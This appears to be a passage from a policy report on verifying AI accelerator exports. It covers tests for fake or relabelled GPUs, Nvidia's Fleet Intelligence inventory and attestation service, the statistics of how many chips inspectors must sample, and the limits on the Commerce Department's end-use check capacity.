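A registry could measure laboratories' miss rates by routinely sending them a few dozen cards a year, mixing genuine cards with ones it knows to be fake, and counting the mistakes. This would also discourage laboratories from being lenient with the holders who pay them.

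### The checks against five fakes

The table assumes a careful forger who has copied a valid number onto the label. The "remarked dead card" is a non-working card with a false engraving, like the RTX 4090 fakes.

| Check | Dummy | Remarked dead card | Card with false firmware | Cheaper working part | Controlled chip sold as a lesser one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paperwork | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless two parties' records conflict |
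| Label | Misses it, unless the number is a known duplicate | The same | The same | The same | The same |
| Software query | Catches it if the inspector insists on an answer from that unit | No answer, but the holder has an excuse | Misses it | Catches it on the inspector's system, misses it on the holder's | The same as for the cheaper part |
| Attestation | Catches it, unless a distant chip answers | No answer, but the holder has an excuse | Catches altered firmware; another model's genuine firmware may need Nvidia's records | Catches it | Catches it if Nvidia matches the identifier to a model |
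| Benchmark | Catches it | Shows that it doesn't work, not that it is false | Catches an overstated card | Catches it | Misses it if the holder slows it down |
| Laboratory | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the two models use different dies | Catches it if the dies or memory differ | The same as for the cheaper part |

The attestation row applies only to accelerators with keys. The A100 and older accelerators have none, so an inspector who suspects that one is understated has to go straight from the software query to removing the heat sink.

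Electronic checks can't distinguish a dead fake from a genuine card that has failed, because neither works. A registry can solve most of this problem by refusing to count any chip that can't be identified electronically and giving the holder a fixed time to repair it, return it or hand it over for examination.

### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, is the nearest thing to such checks running at scale. Nvidia announced it in December 2025, describing it as optional software that customers would install themselves, mainly to track temperature, power use and failing parts. It became generally available in May 2026.

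The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data from the server and its GPUs to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, a new machine appears in the operator's list within about one to five minutes. The operator creates an enrolment token and supplies the site names used to sort machines, so a site name in the list is the operator's own description.

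NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* sets out what the service records for each server, and it reads much like a draft registry entry. It includes:

- the GPU type, count, serial numbers and unique numbers;
- driver and firmware versions;
- the server's internet addresses, with a city, country and coordinates;
- when the server joined the service, and when it left;
- the result of an integrity check.

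The date a server leaves is recorded whether the operator removes the server or the service drops it automatically, so a registry could ask about every departure.

The integrity check runs attestation daily or on request. According to Nvidia's post on the general release, the service compares each GPU's signed measurements with Nvidia's reference values and shows a pass or a fail. It does this only for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, can join the service but get no attestation, even though they support it. For these chips, Fleet Intelligence relies on what the holder's computer reports, which a dishonest administrator can change. The chips in Operation Gatekeeper, and some of those in the Supermicro-linked case, were H100s or H200s.

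Operators can download the inventory as a signed file for auditors. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that a valid signature shows Nvidia's service produced the file and nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the data the servers sent was accurate. The operator can also filter a report by site, group or date before downloading it, so a file with a valid signature may leave out part of the fleet. An auditor should watch the operator generate an unfiltered report or, better, get one directly from Nvidia.

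On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that non-US neocloud providers, which specialise in renting out AI computing power, must use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the group as some of the overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. On that wording, the requirement does not cover foreign universities, telephone companies or manufacturers that buy accelerators for their own use, or distributors with boxed servers in a warehouse.

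### Objections and replies

When Nvidia first described the service, Tom's Hardware pointed out that an optional tool may do little to stop smugglers. The new requirement partly addresses this, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to customers who ignore it, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date. The obvious penalty is to stop selling to those customers, which Nvidia can do without anyone's permission.

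Coverage is still small. Nvidia counts more than 100,000 GPUs in the service, fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not published how many accelerators its non-US neocloud customers own, so the share that the rule would bring in is unknown. A complete rollout would still make staged servers easier to detect, because neither a dummy nor a real server in an unopened box can run the agent. If Nvidia compared the machines it had sold a customer with those that had enrolled, thousands of staged servers would show up as not enrolled, and the customer would have to explain all of them at once.

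The location data is weaker than the identity data. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported in December 2025 that the software would estimate a GPU's location from the delay between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet location services. Nvidia had not formally confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* still describes the location as approximate.

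An approximate location can be enough to show export officials that a chip is not in China. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost twice as far. But the delay only locates whatever sends the reply, and if that is the agent, it locates the computer the agent runs on. Locating the chip requires timing a reply that the chip itself has signed, and Nvidia's published description of the service doesn't include such a test.

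Another complaint is that tracking tools are a security risk. In the summer of 2025, China accused Nvidia of building backdoors (hidden means of access) into its chips. Nvidia denied this and also opposed American proposals for kill switches that could disable exported chips remotely. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports the company's position that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and that hackers would use any such feature. A reader comment on Schneier's security blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) pointed out that a remote shutdown command can't reach a server farm that blocks outside connections.

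Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence is none of these things. The agent can read data but can't change the GPU's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects. The documentation (NVIDIA, 2026) also describes an offline mode in which the agent writes to local files. This reply is convincing about sabotage but less so about confidentiality. Outside offline mode, a foreign cloud company still has to send an American supplier a current list of its machines and their network addresses, which some governments will dislike even though the code is public.

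Open code also lets anyone build an altered agent that reports whatever they want, and the holder decides which version runs. Attestation protects the Blackwell results from this, because an altered agent can't sign for a chip. The holder controls the machine, so keeping the code secret would not have protected the Hopper results for long, and publishing it probably does little harm.

Nvidia knows more about its chips than anyone else, but it profits from sales that an honest inspection of its customers might stop. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Fleet Intelligence helps to detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and called for a partnership with the government. It would be reasonable for Nvidia to supply the identifiers and records, and for officials to choose the sites and make the final judgment.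 BIS could also ask for the raw signed reports from the chips and verify them itself, which would leave Nvidia less room to overlook a problem.

Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers after delivery. Some physical inspection is unavoidable, because software can't examine a card that its holder has never plugged in or show what is under a heat sink. But customers can block these visits. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. A registry could treat a refused inspection as a failed one, so that it wouldn't have to prove what the inspectors would have found.

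## How many chips an inspector has to test

Even when a customer lets an inspector into a large data centre, the inspector can't test every accelerator, so he tests a random sample. The number of chips he needs to test depends mostly on the share of registry entries that are false and on how accurate his test is, and much less on the size of the site.

### The chance of finding a false entry

Let N be the number of registry entries at the site, D the number that are false, and n the number the inspector tests. Assume for now that his test catches every false part. He misses the fraud only if all n chips come from the N − D true entries, so his chance of detecting it is 1 minus the probability of that.

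C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The inspector could draw C(N, n) different samples, all equally likely, and C(N − D, n) of them contain no false entry. The chance P of finding at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose a site has ten entries, two of them false, and the inspector tests three at random. There are 120 possible samples, and 56 of them miss both false entries. The probability P that the sample includes at least one false entry is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

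At a large site, taking out one chip hardly changes the mix, so each draw has almost the same chance, 1 − D/N, of landing on a true entry. That gives a simpler formula:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)^n

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, the inspector has to test 59 chips if 5 percent of the entries are false and 299 if 1 percent are. Small sites require fewer tests. With 100 entries, five of them false, the exact formula gives 45. At larger sites the number depends almost entirely on the share of entries that are false, so if that share is 5 percent, 59 chips are enough for 5,000 accelerators or 500,000.

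If 5 percent of a site's entries are false, a sample of 59 has only a 5 percent chance of coming back clean. If 1 percent are false, the chance is more than 50 percent. A clean sample of 59 therefore does not make the site 95 percent likely to be honest.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses the same formula for audits of private data. An auditor who checks a tenth of the items has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10 percent chance of finding the bad item if there is just one.

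*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2023, applied the simpler formula to a registry of all exported chips. It aimed for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 10,000 smuggled chips in a stock of 1 million, which takes 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months comes to about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. In a stock of 10 million, the same 10,000 chips would make up 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and BIS would need about 5,000 inspections a year.

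The target of 10,000 now looks small next to Epoch AI's estimates of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. A worldwide sample would mostly confirm that smuggling happens, which officials already know. To find out who is smuggling, officials need a sample from each holder. Testing 59 chips from each of 100 holders would take 5,900 tests.

One proposal for a chip register, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), argues that random audits "would probably be enough" to catch diversion, because a large training run needs so many chips. A small sample is enough when one holder loses a large share of its stock. If a register had listed Megaspeed's 136,000 imports and 50,000 were missing, an inspector who asked to see seven at random would have had a better than 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. But if 10,000 chips were missing, spread evenly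 across a register of 10 million, the inspector would have to test 2,995 to have the same chance.

### Tests that miss some fakes

No real test catches everything. Let s be the probability that the test exposes a false part when the inspector applies it to one. Each draw then finds a false entry with probability s × D/N, and the formula becomes:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − sD/N)^n

The table shows how many chips the inspector must test for a 95 percent chance of at least one detection.

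| Share of entries that are false | s = 1 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.1 | s = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 59 | 99 | 598 | No number is enough |
| 1 percent | 299 | 498 | 2,995 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,992 | 29,956 | No number is enough |

As a shortcut, the answer is close to 3 divided by s times the false share.

The last column covers the label check at a site where the holder has moved the genuine labels onto dummies. Every label is correct, so s is close to zero, and an inspector could read them all and find nothing wrong.

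A good test on a few chips can beat a poor test on all of them. Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators, 500 of them false, and a label check catches one false part in 1,000. Reading every label would take about 167 hours at a minute each and have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one false part. A test that catches 95 percent of false parts would have a 95 percent chance of finding one after only 62 randomly chosen chips, which would take less than 16 hours at 15 minutes each.

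Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming with attestation of a powered-on chip. If inspectors request attestation only where the serial number looks wrong, they will never request it for a dummy with a genuine label. They should also pick some chips for attestation at random, whatever the labels show.

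The formula also assumes that the test's misses are independent, which may not hold at a single site. If the test would catch 60 percent of the fakes there and miss the rest, testing more chips helps. But a diverter is more likely to make all his fakes the same way. In that case, s = 0.6 may mean a 60 percent chance that the test can detect fakes made that way, and P cannot exceed 60 percent however many chips the inspector tests. A different kind of test would then help more than a bigger sample.

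### Mismatches at honest sites

Honest sites will have some wrong entries too, because staff swap a failed card, a workshop moves a chip to a new board or somebody mistypes a number. If 0.5 percent of entries at honest sites are mismatched, a sample of 99 will produce about 0.5 false alarms on average, and 39 percent of honest sites will have at least one.

The 0.5 percent is an assumption, but there is some evidence for it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the figure is rough. CNAS had guessed a failure rate of about 5 percent a year for the A100, based on its specification sheet and an older supercomputer. If that were right and an honest holder recorded none of a year's replacements, a sample of 99 of its chips would contain about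 five mismatches. No general register exists yet, so the rate of clerical errors is unknown.

The next table compares an honest site with one where 5 percent of the entries are false. It assumes 99 tests, s = 0.6 and the same 0.5 percent rate of honest mismatches at both sites.

| Mismatches found | Honest site | Site with 5 percent false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 3% |
| One | 30% | 11% |
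| Two | 7% | 19% |
| Three or more | 1% | 67% |

Exactly one mismatch is nearly three times as likely at the honest site as at the dishonest one, so it is poor evidence of fraud. Three or more are strong evidence. But an inspector who acts only on three or more will miss a third of dishonest sites, so 99 tests no longer give him a 95 percent chance of catching one. To restore that chance, he has to test about 220 chips and act on four or more mismatches, which would wrongly accuse about one honest site in 40.

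Some mismatches are stronger evidence of fraud than others, which a simple count ignores. If a card's number is wrong but the manufacturer lists its die under the same holder, the card was probably repaired. A working card of a lesser model is very unlikely to have a registered H100's number on its label by accident, so one such card should be enough to start an investigation. An inspector who finds a plastic die has enough evidence to conclude an investigation.

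Clerical errors also come in batches. If a technician scans a rack one row off, dozens of entries will be wrong at once, and the inspector's sample may well include several. The inspector can distinguish this from diversion by reading the rest of the rack. After a scanning error all the registered numbers will still be in the building, recorded against the wrong slots, while after diversion some will be missing.

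For the remaining cases, the holder should have a short deadline to produce a repair record from the manufacturer, since a record that the holder writes after the visit proves little.

### When the sample is not random

Every figure so far assumes that each entry was equally likely to be selected and that the holder couldn't change what the inspector would find. If the site picks the chips, it controls D/N among the chips it offers. In the Supermicro-linked case, one defendant allegedly worked with the customer's executives to manage access during audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

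*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name the chips by their unique identifiers and the operator give access to them. This requires a list that the operator didn't write, which BIS mostly lacks. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and export records show cumulative shipments, which can differ from what is on site today, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres with special BIS approval must keep logs and report twice a year.

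The person who chooses which chips to test can also cheat, as a "friendly" auditor might. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* is about drawing a sample without relying on any one person's honesty. A registry could use such a method to make it harder for a bribed inspector to rig the selection, or for an aggrieved holder to claim that it was rigged.

Advance notice also undermines the calculation, because a holder with 1,000 entries and 50 missing chips can borrow 50 for the week of the visit, making D zero during the inspection. The nuclear paper recommends short notice and random timing. Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check without a visit, in which BIS would name random serial numbers and the holder would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office.

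The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It leaves little time for a shipment, but Hong Kong is only a few hours' flight from Singapore, and somebody could carry one accelerator back in a suitcase. Retrieving 59 chips from 59 working servers in China would be much harder. The holder could also move the label to a different chip, so embassy staff would have to read the number in the die. CNAS estimated that a similar scheme with capacity for 30,000 chips would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it fixed. At its figure of $200 per inspection, using the full capacity would cost closer to $17 million.

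Moving the same chips between two sites that inspectors visit on different days also defeats the formula, because both samples pass. The inspectors should draw one sample from the sites' combined list and keep it secret until inspectors are at both sites.

If the holder says that a chip on the list is away for repair, the inspector may pick another to test instead. An inspector who does this for every missing chip will never record a false entry. A missing chip has to stay in the sample and count as a failure until the holder produces it.

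Inspectors can test suspicious holders more heavily than others. If 1 percent of entries worldwide are false, and nine tenths of those sit with a suspicious tenth of the holders, 32 random tests in that tenth are as likely to find a false entry as 299 random tests across all holders. But smugglers will try to look like the other nine tenths. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) states that no item that could be the false one should be exempt from testing. CNAS would inspect trusted firms less often, which fits this rule, but it would also exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer while such purchases remain a small part of the market, so a smuggler could avoid inspection by buying eight at a time.

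Repeated sampling makes small diversions easier to catch. With 99 tests and s = 0.6, a site with 1 percent false entries has a 45 percent chance of failing. Over five yearly samples that rises to 95 percent, provided the false entries remain and the test doesn't miss the same fakes every year. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) also plans its checks for illicit AI training in repeated rounds, and it assumes that the cheater uses as few chips as possible. Registry designers should make the same assumption and set D at the smallest diversion they care about. For BIS that may be fairly large. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement broadly aims to disrupt big smuggling rings, because stopping every chip is impossible.

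### What the Commerce Department can manage

The government's nearest equivalent to these inspections is the end-use check, in which an official confirms that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks, or about 1,620. According to the findings of a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, these officers did more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries the year before. The number they did therefore rose by at most about 16 percent, less than a comparison with the 1,840 total would suggest.

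BIS has few officers to do these checks. Axios (2025) put their number at 12 in June 2025. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He runs the bureau and was asking for money, but his complaint that its enforcement staff are "spread too thin" is plausible. Each officer did between 65 and 135 checks a year, depending on which headcount applies, and those checks covered all controlled exports, not just AI chips.

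One check can cover a whole sample, though, because a check is a visit. Testing 99 chips in 99 different servers at a quarter of an hour each takes about 25 hours, or three working days. Nobody has published how many foreign sites hold controlled accelerators. If there were 200, sampling each once a year would take 600 working days, the full time of about three officers, or perhaps six with travel. That is feasible, but it would take up a large share of a staff of 25 who already have other work. BIS could cover more sites with the same staff by pinging every chip that has a key and sending officers mainly to the sites that don't respond. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding private auditors accredited by BIS, a system that does not exist yet.

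By the formula, the share of exports that the officers check hardly matters, though critics often point to how small it is. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 post-shipment checks on 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, about one in 10,000. If 1 percent of those exports had been diverted, 174 random checks with a perfect test would have had an 83 percent chance of finding at least one. Staff aim the checks at risky shipments, so the real chance was probably higher.

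The audit also found that officers never carried out 23 of the 642 checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five years. Another 76 stayed open in the bureau's case system past its deadlines, half of them for more than a year. BIS rates each check favourable, unfavourable or unverified, and unverified covers cases where the buyer won't cooperate or the officer can't find the goods. Staff are supposed to put the buyer on a watch list after an unfavourable or unverified check. In 13 of the late cases they hadn't, and in five they hadn't opened the preliminary investigation that the rules require. Finding that a sampled chip is missing does little good if its holder can keep ordering while the result waits for action. Supervisors learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the case system can't alert them to overdue checks and they have to look up each one by hand.
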